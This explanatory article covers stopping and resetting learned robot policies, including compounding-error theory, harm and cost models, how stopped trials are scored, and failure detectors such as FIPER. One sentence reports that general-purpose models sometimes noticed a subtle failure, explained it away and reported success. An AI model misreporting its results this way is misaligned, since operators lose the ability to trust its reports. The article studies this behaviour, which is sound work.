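# Early termination and environment reset as safety mechanisms for robots that learn from demonstrations

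## What does it mean to stop a robot's attempt and reset the scene?

Early termination and environment reset are linked safety measures for robots that run learned control programs. Early termination means ending a robot's attempt at a task before its time limit because the attempt appears to be failing or has become unsafe. An environment reset means returning the robot and the objects around it to a valid start state. Engineers can combine the two in a loop where the robot stops, the scene is reset, and the robot tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The loop is especially relevant to robots that learn by copying people, because the recordings they learn from seldom show how to recover from errors.

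Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a counter into an open drawer. It must grasp the cup, carry it over, lower it in and let go. The gripper may close without catching the cup, the cup may tip over, or the arm may jam the cup against the drawer's front edge and keep pushing.

### From demonstrations to an attempt

To teach the arm, a person performs the task many times by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint readings and the commands. Each recording is a demonstration. Training on these demonstrations produces a policy, the program that turns camera images and joint readings into robot actions. Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, where the policy learns to predict the person's action from the image. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto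 and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, trained policies this way to push a bowl of fake fruit, flip a pancake and fold a shirt.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the drawer", and output robot actions. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, write such a policy as

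$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, I)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current image, $I$ is the instruction, $\theta$ is the network's trained weights, and $a_t$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy outputs together. The robot doesn't have to execute the whole chunk. In *Rho* (2026), a technical report on a VLA for two-armed robots, the policy outputs chunks of 16 actions on LIBERO, a simulated household benchmark, and the robot executes eight before the policy receives a new image. Between images, the arm moves on slightly old information, which matters when someone wants to stop it.

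An attempt is one run of the policy from a start state until success, a stop or the time limit. (The literature also says rollout, episode or trial.)

The recorded demonstrations mostly show successes. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, point out that a policy can therefore drop or topple something and end up in a situation that resembles very little in its training data. Extra time rarely rescues such an attempt. When they doubled the step limit on LIBERO's ten long, multi-step tasks, the success rates of three VLAs rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

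Zhao and colleagues describe one way this happens. In demonstrations, the arm's position is correlated with the stage of the task, so a policy can learn to use position as a proxy for stage. An arm above the drawer may then perform the lowering and releasing movements even though the cup is still on the counter.

### The loop, step by step

1. The policy acts. It receives an image and outputs a chunk, and the robot executes some or all of it.
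2. Something monitors the attempt. This can be a person beside an emergency stop, a fixed rule, or a failure detector, meaning a program that watches an attempt and raises an alarm when it appears to be failing. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) uses about the simplest rule there is: if the robot stays stuck on one stage for 30 seconds, the experimenters stop it.
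3. The attempt stops. Leftover actions from the current chunk have to go too, or the arm may carry on with a plan made for a cup that has since moved. In *RESETTLE* (2026), a recovery method for VLAs, triggering a recovery discards the policy's pending actions.
4. The arm, or the arm and the objects, return to an earlier state.
5. The policy tries again, normally with the same weights as before.
6. When the restart limit runs out, the loop gives up and leaves the problem to a person. A limit of $R$ restarts allows $K = R + 1$ attempts, so two restarts mean three attempts at the cup.

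Trying again with an unchanged policy helps with what *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls slips, but not with traps. A slip is a small error of execution, such as a missed grasp, and repeating the action will usually fix it. A trap is a situation in which the strategy itself fails. The paper's example is a lock that opens counterclockwise, where a policy that always turns the key clockwise will stall every time.

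*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop to test policies on real robots around the clock. The system starts from a randomized arrangement and runs the policy for a set number of steps. A trained classifier then labels the outcome, and a second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations of tidying up, resets the scene. If repeated resets fail, for instance because an object has fallen out of reach, the system messages an on-call person. In 24 hours of opening and closing a drawer, about 850 attempts, it needed human help three times. Unlike the safety loop, AutoEval resets after every attempt, successful or not, but its results suggest that resetting can run with little supervision when the scene is simple enough.

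### Four responses that are easy to confuse

"Stop and reset" can refer to different physical actions. Zhao and colleagues divide the state of the world into the state of the robot (the pose of its hand and whether the gripper is open or shut) and the state of the environment (where all the objects are). These actions differ in which part they restore and how far back.

| Response | The arm afterwards | The cup and drawer afterwards |
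|---|---|---|
| Stopping and staying still | Where it stopped | As the failure left them |
| Arm retreat | Back along its recent path | As the failure left them, unless the arm bumps them on the way |
| Return to a saved intermediate point | In the pose for a chosen stage | Arranged for that stage, for example with the cup in the gripper above the drawer |
| Full scene reset | In its start pose | Cup upright on the counter, drawer open |

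Suppose the arm has knocked the cup on its side. Staying still only prevents a second knock, and the task remains undone until a person steps in. Staying still also differs from cutting the power. The operating guidance in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, a test of household tasks (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), calls for the arm to hold its position wherever disabling it could let it sag.

Landeg and Tambe built arm retreat. When the predicted chance of failure crosses a threshold, a controller pauses the policy, replays the arm's recent motion in reverse, and then returns control to it. It also reverses the gripper, so a retreat past the moment of grasping releases the cup. A cap limits the number of retreats per attempt. Retreat suits a missed grasp, where the cup still stands upright and only the arm is in the wrong place. If the cup has toppled, the arm returns to a familiar pose, but the scene is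 still unfamiliar to the policy, and contact on the way back may have pushed the cup further.

Resetting to an intermediate point saves the robot from redoing the easy part of a task. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that trains policies on real robots, uses this method for tasks that need precise contact. The reset places the robot at the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before a pin enters its hole. Attempts that start there don't show whether the robot can still do the earlier stages. A full scene reset avoids this problem but takes the most work, because someone or something has to put every object back.

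The literature uses these terms loosely. In *FLARE*, "Reset" is a learned skill that the robot uses to right the toppled cup before resuming the main task. This restores a workable state, which may not be the starting one. Policies also sometimes recover without any outside response. *PEAfowl* (2026), which describes a two-armed policy with no failure detector, notes that the policy may reattempt a missed grasp because the next image still shows the object within reach. In that case, the attempt continues without a stop.

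Most of the difficulty is in matching the response to the failure. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark that grades failures by how much recovery they need, reports that a retry or an adjusted next action fixes many mild failures. Severe failures often require restoring an object, the robot or the surroundings first, and each added step can also fail.

### What the loop is for

In deployment, meaning real use in a home or factory, the loop protects people and property. An arm that has wedged the cup against the drawer can crack the cup, bend the runners or hit someone who reaches in to help, and a stop limits how long that goes on. Restarting takes human work. Xie and colleagues observe that what is a scene reset in a simulator would require a person to rearrange the scene by hand in a real home, which is why they rank success on the first attempt above success after several. *Habilis-β*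 (2026) imitates production conditions with a continuous run, typically an hour long. Whenever a task cycle overruns its time limit or an operator aborts it, the experimenters log an intervention, reset, and let the run continue. Under that protocol, a stop counts as a demand on human attention, as it probably would for a factory manager.

In evaluation, the first purpose of stopping and resetting is to keep the equipment intact. Zhou and colleagues confine the arm to a safe region of the workspace so that a poor policy cannot wreck the robot or the scene. The second purpose is to make the next trial fair, which depends on how the scene is reset. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting layouts. Both policies always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. If the testers had drawn different layouts for each policy, one could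 have looked far better than the other by luck.

Besides luck, the person resetting the scene can bias the result. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) observed this in *RoboChallenge*, an online service for testing policies on real robots. Testers with a stake in the result found the spots where the policy tended to succeed and kept placing the object there. To prevent this, *RoboChallenge* lays a reference photograph over the live camera picture, and the tester moves things until the two match. As a further control, *Rho* gives every model one trial from each starting arrangement, with a full reset before each trial.

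During training, stops also affect what the policy learns. Behavior cloning on a fixed set of recordings involves no attempts by the robot, so there is nothing to stop. Stops and resets become relevant when a policy practices on its own, for example in reinforcement learning, where it improves by trial and error using a reward signal. In *ENPIRE*, crossing a hard safety limit ends the episode immediately, counts as a task failure and triggers an automatic reset. The limit protects the hardware, but it also determines which experiences the policy learns from and which of them are labeled failures.

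### How a stopped attempt counts

Whether a stopped attempt goes down as a failure sounds like bookkeeping, but it can move a published success rate a good deal.

Yu and colleagues used strict rules to score GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as it controlled two arms through 16 household tasks, including nesting one cup in another and pulling a drawer out five centimeters and pushing it back. The model received no demonstrations of these tasks, so it is not an imitation learner, but the same rules would work for any policy. Each trial begins with the objects and arms reset. On the real robot, a trial ends when the model signals that it has finished or gives up, when an operator stops it or takes over, or when the arm's controller makes a protective stop, which happens if the model commands a movement beyond what the joints can do. Giving up, takeovers and protective stops all count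 as failures. If an operator halts the robot after confirming that it has finished the task unaided, the trial still counts as a success.

The same protocol also keeps teams from making extra attempts within a single trial. An unfinished run that resumes with its history intact remains the same trial, and a new trial begins only after a fresh reset. With only three trials per task, each one has a large effect on the success rate. The model succeeded with the real drawer in two of three trials, and one more protective stop would have reduced that to one.

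*PEAfowl* is about as strict. A trial fails if the robot needs manual correction, if the scene needs manual recovery before the trial ends, or if two minutes pass without success. *Rho* sorts interruptions by cause. An interruption caused by the policy's behavior counts as a failure, but if an unrelated camera, communication or hardware fault occurs before the policy has done anything meaningful, the trial is repeated after a reset. This seems right, since a dropped camera connection carries no information about the policy.

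Zhou and colleagues' system, by contrast, re-runs any trial in which a motor fails and leaves the interrupted trial out of the success rate. Yet in the run they analyzed in detail, they trace the motor failures to harsh contact with the scene, which is a result of how the policy moved the arm. Suppose that out of ten attempts at the cup, six succeed, two run out of time and two hit the drawer hard enough to trip a motor. The success rate is 60% if the collisions count as failures, but six of eight, or 75%, if they are left out. The system does report motor failures separately, but a reader who looks only at the success rate will overrate a rough policy.

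Restarts make success rates even harder to compare. Xie and colleagues report success on the first attempt and within three attempts separately, at 50.0% and 86.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Xiao and colleagues count a task as done if the robot completes it within a fixed number of retries, which they set to eight in their experiments. Neither convention is wrong, but a success rate measured under one is a poor guide to the rate under the other.

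Partial credit is another option. Yakefu and colleagues score "opening the drawer" out of ten: two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning the gripper toward the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning the arm. An attempt that ends with the gripper at the handle earns five points but still counts as a failure in the success rate.

Under the strict rule, which allows no restarts, a stop can never raise the success rate. An attempt that would have failed still counts as a failure, and a false alarm turns an attempt that would have succeeded into one. The success rate also omits any damage the stop prevented, such as a broken cup. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a written checklist for each task that records events such as collisions alongside overall success. In their pancake experiment, one policy hit something in 2 of 17 runs, while the other two policies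 never did.

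## Why can stopping early prevent further damage?

The success rate doesn't count damage such as a broken cup, so the case for stopping early depends on what a robot does between its first error and the end of the attempt. Policies trained by imitation tend to behave badly in that interval, and researchers identified one reason long before vision-language-action models (VLAs) existed.

### How one error leads to more

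Behavior cloning trains a policy on the situations that the demonstrator got into. Once the robot runs, the policy's own actions determine what the camera sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore compound, with a total cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

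$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator on the states the demonstrator visits.

Until its first mistake, the policy stays among the demonstrator's states and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, so the chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most about $\varepsilon t$. After a mistake, it may be in a state the demonstrations never covered, where $\varepsilon$ no longer describes its error rate, so in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. Summing $\varepsilon t$ over all $T$ steps gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, which is within the bound.

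If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and each mistake spoils only its own step, an average of 0.1 steps will be spoiled. That average rises to about 4.9 if the first mistake also spoils every step after it.

Ross and colleagues also show when the extra cost grows more slowly. Suppose the policy keeps its error rate at $\varepsilon$ even on the states it reaches by itself, and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $u$ stays small. For a missed grasp, $u$ is small because a person could regrasp in a few steps, but for a shattered cup it is large because even the demonstrator can't undo the damage.

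A prompt stop has a similar effect. If it always comes within $d$ steps of the first mistake, and nothing bad happens afterwards, a mistake can spoil at most $d$ steps and the expected cost is at most $dT\varepsilon$. With $d = 4$, the cost in the example falls from 4.9 to at most 0.4. (This leaves out the cost of the unfinished task.)

### What recent theory has changed

Behavior cloning can avoid this quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. For a deterministic demonstrator and one policy shared across all time steps, the paper proves that the learned policy's shortfall in reward grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward is also fixed, such as one point for finishing, the shortfall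 does not depend on length. The proof assumes that the set of policies under consideration contains the demonstrator's.

These favorable results mostly don't apply to robot arms. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that such results require a very exact match to the demonstrator's actions, which is feasible for a choice among chess moves but not for a continuous joint command. They prove that the ratio of a smooth, deterministic policy's execution error to its training error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. Action chunks or sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid the problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds another exponential dependence for any method that learns only from recordings of a noisy demonstrator.

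Most current robot policies use action chunks, so the exponential result may not apply to them. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) confirms that chunking reduces compounding error. Some of the benefit comes from basing an action on an older image, which reflects fewer of the policy's recent errors.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to a single action in twelve simulated tasks and tracked how far the robot drifted from its undisturbed course. On a simple lifting task, with the rest of the demonstrated actions replayed unchanged, the drift grew fast enough to at least double in eight steps from 70% of the starting states. Measured over 24 steps, it grew that fast from only 21% of them, because most of the growth came early and then leveled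 off. There was no starting state from which the drift clearly shrank. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth but rarely reversed it.

These were small nudges rather than toppled cups, and the leveling off suggests that the worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for many ordinary errors. But these results give little reason to expect a cloned policy to recover on its own.

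### Why the policy carries on

A cloned policy usually has no separate step that checks whether the last action worked. *LIBERO-RECOVER*, whose 2,178 scenarios come from policy failures in simulation, describes a robot that misses a black bowl and then carries its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. The policy may be using the arm's position as a sign of progress, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

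Evidence of failure is often clearly visible. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the policy still performed the grasp where the bottle normally stood. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always closed it at the requested object's old location, on the wrong object. The sixth reached the right object in 42 of 200 attempts.

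A rule outside the policy can respond to evidence that the policy doesn't use. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry in a contest of simulated household tasks. It reports that robots got stuck after closing the gripper on air, because the training data had almost no examples of reopening it. The team added a rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in training. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

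General-purpose models that reason in words do better, but not reliably. Xie and colleagues found that when a failure was visually subtle, these models often described the anomaly, gave a harmless explanation for it and reported success.

Carrying on can also make the scene worse. In another case from *LIBERO-RECOVER*, a bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle. The policy reaches straight for the bottle, hits the bowl again and pushes the objects further from any arrangement it could handle. Across the benchmark's goal-oriented tasks, the average success rate was 35.5% from states before the failure and 4.0% from states after it. On its largest suite, the rate fell from 26.2% to 0.3%. This fits the earlier finding that doubling the time limit makes few more attempts succeed, since the robot spends the extra time moving among objects that are no longer where they were in its training data.

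### A simple model of the harm

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, define the impact of a robot failure as the probability of a harmful interaction times its severity. Adding time to that definition separates the harm that a stop can limit from the harm that it can't:

$$\text{expected harm} = h_0 + S\,(1 - e^{-\lambda d})$$

The first term, $h_0$, is the expected harm at the moment of failure, such as the cup hitting the floor, which stopping cannot undo. The second term is the harm after that. $S$ is its severity, $\lambda$ is the rate at which damage occurs while the robot keeps running, and $d$ is the number of seconds between the failure and the stop. The exponential comes from multiplying the probabilities of avoiding damage in each short interval.

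In an invented example, the time limit is 60 seconds. At second 10, the arm jams the cup against the drawer and keeps pushing. From then on, damage occurs at a rate of 0.02 per second. Without a stop, the robot pushes for another 50 seconds.

| Seconds from failure to stop | Chance of further damage |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 25 | 39% |
| 50 (no stop) | 63% |

At first, each second of delay adds nearly two percentage points. Stopping after 25 seconds still avoids some damage, but most of the benefit comes from stopping within the first few seconds.

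The constant rate is the weakest assumption. A jammed arm may break the cup almost immediately or hold it harmlessly for a minute. If most of the risk is in the first half second, stopping after two seconds prevents little harm, and any harm that occurs before an alarm can be counted as part of $h_0$.

Collisions with people have the same two parts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek et al., 2022) separates the initial impact from a later phase in which the arm may clamp the person against something. The technical specification it uses, ISO/TS 15066, allows 280 newtons on the back of the hand during the first half second and 140 newtons after that. A stop that begins on contact is too late to prevent the impact, but it can reduce the clamping if the arm doesn't keep pressing.

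Lowering $h_0$ requires measures that are in place before anything goes wrong. In the collision tests, a padded cover cut impact forces by about 40% when the struck object was free to move away. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone should hold it on the side away from the person, so that dropping it does less harm.

### What the reset adds

The model so far assumes that the danger ends when the arm stops. Sometimes it doesn't. A spilled drink can short-circuit electronics or make someone slip, and a cup may be left balancing on the edge of the drawer. Suppose this leftover danger has a rate of only 0.001 per second, a twentieth of the original, and nobody comes for ten minutes. The total chance of damage is then

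$$1 - e^{-(0.02 \times 2 + 0.001 \times 600)} \approx 47\%$$

Most of the benefit of stopping quickly is now lost. Resetting the scene by setting the cup upright and drying the floor removes the remaining danger, which retracting the arm alone would not do.

The reset also returns the policy to states like those in its training data, where its error rate is low. *LIBERO-RECOVER* demonstrates this with one failed attempt at stacking bowls, saving the simulator's state every 20 steps and rerunning the policy from each save. The policy could still finish the task from the two saves before the failure, but from none of the later ones. Although this single attempt was chosen as an illustration, it is close to a direct test of the idea because only the starting state differed between runs. *Rewind-IL* (2026) uses the same reasoning to criticize recovery methods that assume the policy can continue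 from wherever it failed, and it restores an earlier state instead.

However, the arm's position has to match the state of the objects. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), a learned skill for retrieving a peg from under a cover failed when it began with the arm in its home position and the cover already open, because the demonstrations had not included that combination. Sending the arm home can therefore create another unfamiliar state.

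Stopping early is worthwhile even when no reset is possible, because it limits the damage from continued motion. Resetting without an early stop would still give the policy a fresh start, but only after the robot had pushed for the full 50 seconds.

### The price of stopping

Some failing attempts would have recovered on their own, and stopping them early loses those successes. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, policies that started from the mildest failures, where a simple retry was enough, succeeded 7% to 57% of the time, depending on the policy and the set of tasks. From the most severe failures, they succeeded at most 12.4% of the time. Training on recovery examples raised one policy's average success rate across all the scenarios from 20.8% to 25.4%, but its success rate on the ordinary tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%.

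The objection is strongest for policies that are good at repairing their own errors. Xie and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-6 Astra's successful first attempts included an error that the model repaired. A monitor that stopped every attempt at the first error would have cut its first-attempt success rate from 50% to about 6.5%. This is an extreme case, because the tasks contain deliberate traps, and imitation-trained policies recovered much less often on the same benchmark. It still shows that a monitor should stop attempts that are failing rather than every attempt that contains an error.

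Whether a stop pays depends on what is at stake. Let $q$ be the chance that the attempt would recover unaided, $V$ the value of finishing the task, $c$ the cost of the stop and reset, and $\Delta P$ the reduction in the chance of damage. Stopping is worthwhile when

$$\Delta P \cdot S > qV + c$$

In the jammed-cup example, stopping after two seconds reduces the chance of damage by about 0.59. The true reduction would be somewhat smaller, because a recovery would also end the danger. If finishing is worth 1 unit, a reset loses 0.3 units and one attempt in five would recover, then stopping loses 0.5 units on average. It is worthwhile if the damage would be a loss of more than about 0.85 units. A scuffed plastic cup probably falls below that threshold, and an injured hand is far above it. A successful restart also recovers some of the lost value, which reduces the loss from stopping.

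*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also suggests more sensitive alarms where failures could endanger people or damage expensive items. Where a failure would do less harm, the monitor can allow the robot a few seconds to retry the grasp. In the example, waiting five seconds longer raises the chance of damage from 4% to 13%.

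## How can a robot tell that an attempt should be stopped?

To stop a robot within seconds of a failure, a monitor needs something it can measure while the arm is still moving. Most monitors reduce the attempt so far to one number, a score $s_t$, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\gamma_t$:

$$\text{alarm at step } t \iff s_t > \gamma_t$$

A monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the time elapsed, the force on the gripper, or how unusual the camera image is. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms on attempts that would have succeeded. The detection rate is the share of failing attempts on which the monitor raises an alarm at any point, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for successful attempts. Many papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes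 without an alarm. A monitor that flags every attempt has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Clocks and physical limits

The simplest score is elapsed time. A time limit requires only a clock and an estimate of how long a normal attempt takes, and it eventually ends every attempt that doesn't finish the task. But it stops the robot only when the time runs out, so in the jammed-cup example the robot pushes for 50 seconds first.

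A stall monitor shortens the wait by raising an alarm when the arm has barely moved, or the task has stayed at one stage, for a set time. The 30-second rule from the industrial experiments described earlier is an example. The monitor must tolerate some pauses, because certain tasks require the arm to hold still. It would catch the jammed arm, but if it only measures motion, it would miss a robot that carries an empty gripper to the plate at normal speed.

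A robot can compare its position, speed and force readings with fixed limits, as in AutoEval's safe region and ENPIRE's hard limits. These limits work for any policy, but an engineer has to choose them in advance, and a force limit that lets the robot press a lid shut also lets it press about as hard on a cup. The limits detect danger, but an attempt can stay within all of them and still fail, for example by putting the wrong object in the drawer. They can therefore complement a failure detector but not replace one.

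### Where the threshold comes from

An engineer can take a force limit from a safety standard, but nobody knows in advance how unusual an image has to be before the robot should stop. Researchers usually run the policy, keep the successful attempts, and set the threshold near the highest scores from those attempts. A statistical method called conformal prediction determines the exact threshold.

Take $M$ successful attempts and record the highest score that each one reached. A new successful attempt will have a highest score too. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, and all the attempts are independent, its peak is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places when all the peaks are sorted. The chance that it is no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration peak is therefore at least $k/(M+1)$. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below a target $\delta$, this chance must be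 at least $1-\delta$, so the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

With 19 successful attempts and a 10% target, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. A new successful attempt's peak exceeds the 18th smallest of the earlier peaks only if it ranks 19th or 20th out of all 20, which has a probability of 10%.

With 10 attempts and a 5% target, $11 \times 0.95 = 10.45$ rounds up to 11, but there are only 10 peaks, so no finite threshold is guaranteed to meet the target. The only way to be sure of meeting it is never to raise an alarm. A 5% target needs at least 19 successful attempts, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

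A constant threshold can be crude because scores tend to rise and fall with the stages of a task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use a band that changes over time. They compute the average score of successful attempts at each step and add a margin based on how far such attempts deviate from that average. The band has the same kind of guarantee over the whole attempt. However, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* points out that a time-varying threshold works best when successful attempts reach each stage at about the same time. A robot that grasps the cup on its second try may trigger an alarm only because it is behind the usual timing.

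The guarantee covers only false alarms. The calculation leaves out failing attempts, so a monitor that drew one random number per attempt would meet a 10% false-alarm target and miss about 90% of failures. The guarantee also assumes that deployment resembles calibration. New lighting or a different cup can raise the scores of good attempts.

The calculation also has to count attempts rather than images. Ten attempts with 100 images each yield 1,000 scores but only ten independent samples, because images from the same attempt resemble one another. If a designer pools all the images and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, about 5% of images from successful attempts will exceed it. If these false alarms were independent, a successful attempt with 40 decisions would have an 87% chance of at least one.

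### Unfamiliar observations

Cloned policies become unreliable when they leave the states that the demonstrations cover, so distance from those states is a natural score. Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns such a score using only data from successful attempts and combines it with the band just described.

Their best score uses a flow model, a network that learns to transform the policy's observations into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. A familiar observation lands where such noise usually falls, and an unfamiliar one tends to land further out. The score is the squared distance from the center:

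$$s_t = \lVert z(O_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $O_t$ is the recent observation (image features and the robot's own state), and $z$ is the flow model's transformation.

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores, including two from earlier work, on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with two arms. The highest balanced accuracy in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best score was chosen after the tests. The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

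The team also tested the real robots in conditions that differed from those used for calibration. They crumpled the towel and laid a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or gray cleaning towel with a green one. With bands calibrated in familiar conditions, some scores flagged almost every success. Bands calibrated on successes from the new conditions worked better, but someone has to notice the change and collect those successes. The team adds that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved to count as failures. Even so, a monitor that stops such attempts leaves the task unfinished.

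A more basic problem is that an unfamiliar scene may be harmless. *RESETTLE* measured the distance from each current image to the nearest demonstration image on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and instructions. It raised an alarm when two consecutive distances exceeded the threshold. Alarms occurred in 15% to 29% of failing attempts, depending on the type of alteration, and in 6% to 18% of successful ones. When the wording of the instruction changed, successful attempts triggered slightly more alarms than failing ones.

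### Disagreement among planned actions

Many current policies generate each action chunk from random noise, so the same image can lead to different chunks. These chunks are usually similar when the policy can handle the situation, but often vary widely when it can't.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a score called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), which needs no examples of failure. If the robot executes only part of each chunk of planned actions, successive chunks overlap in time. STAC samples many chunks at each decision and measures how much the planned actions for the overlapping steps have changed since the previous decision.

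Sampling makes STAC slow. When Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 samples, each decision took 1.45 seconds, against 0.04 seconds or less for the flow-model score. In nearly all their simulated settings, its alarms came later than the time an average successful attempt takes. STAC can also flag a valid choice as an error. If the hand can pass an obstacle on either side, the sampled plans split between left and right until the policy commits to one, and the sudden change looks like inconsistency.

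*RESETTLE* uses a version that needs less computation, with only two chunks. The policy processes the image once and generates two chunks from different noise. The system measures the distance between them and raises an alarm only when two consecutive distances exceed the threshold. Generating the second chunk added no measurable delay. With QwenPI, one of the VLAs in the study, this score raised an alarm on 78% to 100% of failing attempts, depending on the type of alteration, and on 9% to 43% of successful ones. Image distance raised an alarm on far fewer of the failing attempts.

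The false-alarm rates show the problem with pooling images. The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores for all decisions in the training recordings, yet well over 5% of successful attempts set off an alarm, even with the two-in-a-row rule. The altered scenes probably account for part of the difference. *RESETTLE* reports that five recordings gave nearly the same distribution of scores as the full training set, and recommends calibrating on that few. Five recordings may well be enough to describe a typical decision, but by the conformal formula they cannot support a per-attempt false-alarm target below about 17%.

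### FIPER: requiring both signals

Unfamiliar images are often harmless, and sampled actions can disagree briefly during a good attempt. FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raises an alarm only when its scores for image unfamiliarity and action disagreement are both high.

Its observation score uses random network distillation. The method starts with a network $g$ that has random weights and never changes. A second network, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on observations from successful attempts. On similar observations, the two outputs match closely. On unfamiliar ones, $f_\theta$ has had no training that would make them match, so the gap between them serves as the score:

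$$s_{\text{RND}}(O_t) = \lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert_2$$

Both networks take the policy's internal summary of the image as input, rather than the raw pixels. This summary leaves out many details that have no effect on the policy.

The other score is action-chunk entropy. The policy generates a batch of chunks for the same observation, between 30 and 256 in the experiments. For each future step $i$ in a chunk of $H$ steps, the program divides the space of planned hand positions into cells $c$ and computes the share $p_{i,c}$ of the batch in each cell. It then adds up the entropies:

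$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \sum_{c} p_{i,c} \log_2 p_{i,c}$$

Suppose half the plans pass left of an obstacle and half pass right, and each half falls in one cell. The entropy at that step is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the plans scatter evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. Only the scattered plans suggest trouble, but variance, a more obvious measure of disagreement, could be larger for the two clear routes.

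FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent decisions, so that a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. With $\eta_O$ and $\eta_A$ as the sums for observations and actions, the rule is

$$\text{alarm} \iff \eta_O > \gamma_O \ \text{ and } \ \eta_A > \gamma_A$$

Raising the alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds keeps the conformal guarantee. The alarm then requires the action sum to exceed its conformal threshold, which happens in at most a share $\delta$ of successful attempts. If either sum alone could raise the alarm, the bound would double to $2\delta$.

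The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). Each task had its own policy, and none was a VLA. To provoke failures, the researchers changed conditions such as block sizes, target positions and the twist of the rope. They calibrated on 50 successful attempts per simulated task and 10 per real task. The results are averages over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

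| Task | Test attempts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.32 |
| Stacking | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.28 |
| Pushing the T | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.32 |
| Rope pretzel | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Chair | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.27 |

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, against 69% for the flow-model score and 68% for STAC in the same tests. Action entropy alone reached 74% and random network distillation alone 67%, so most of the performance comes from action entropy. The best results are from the real robots, but each is based on 20 attempts.

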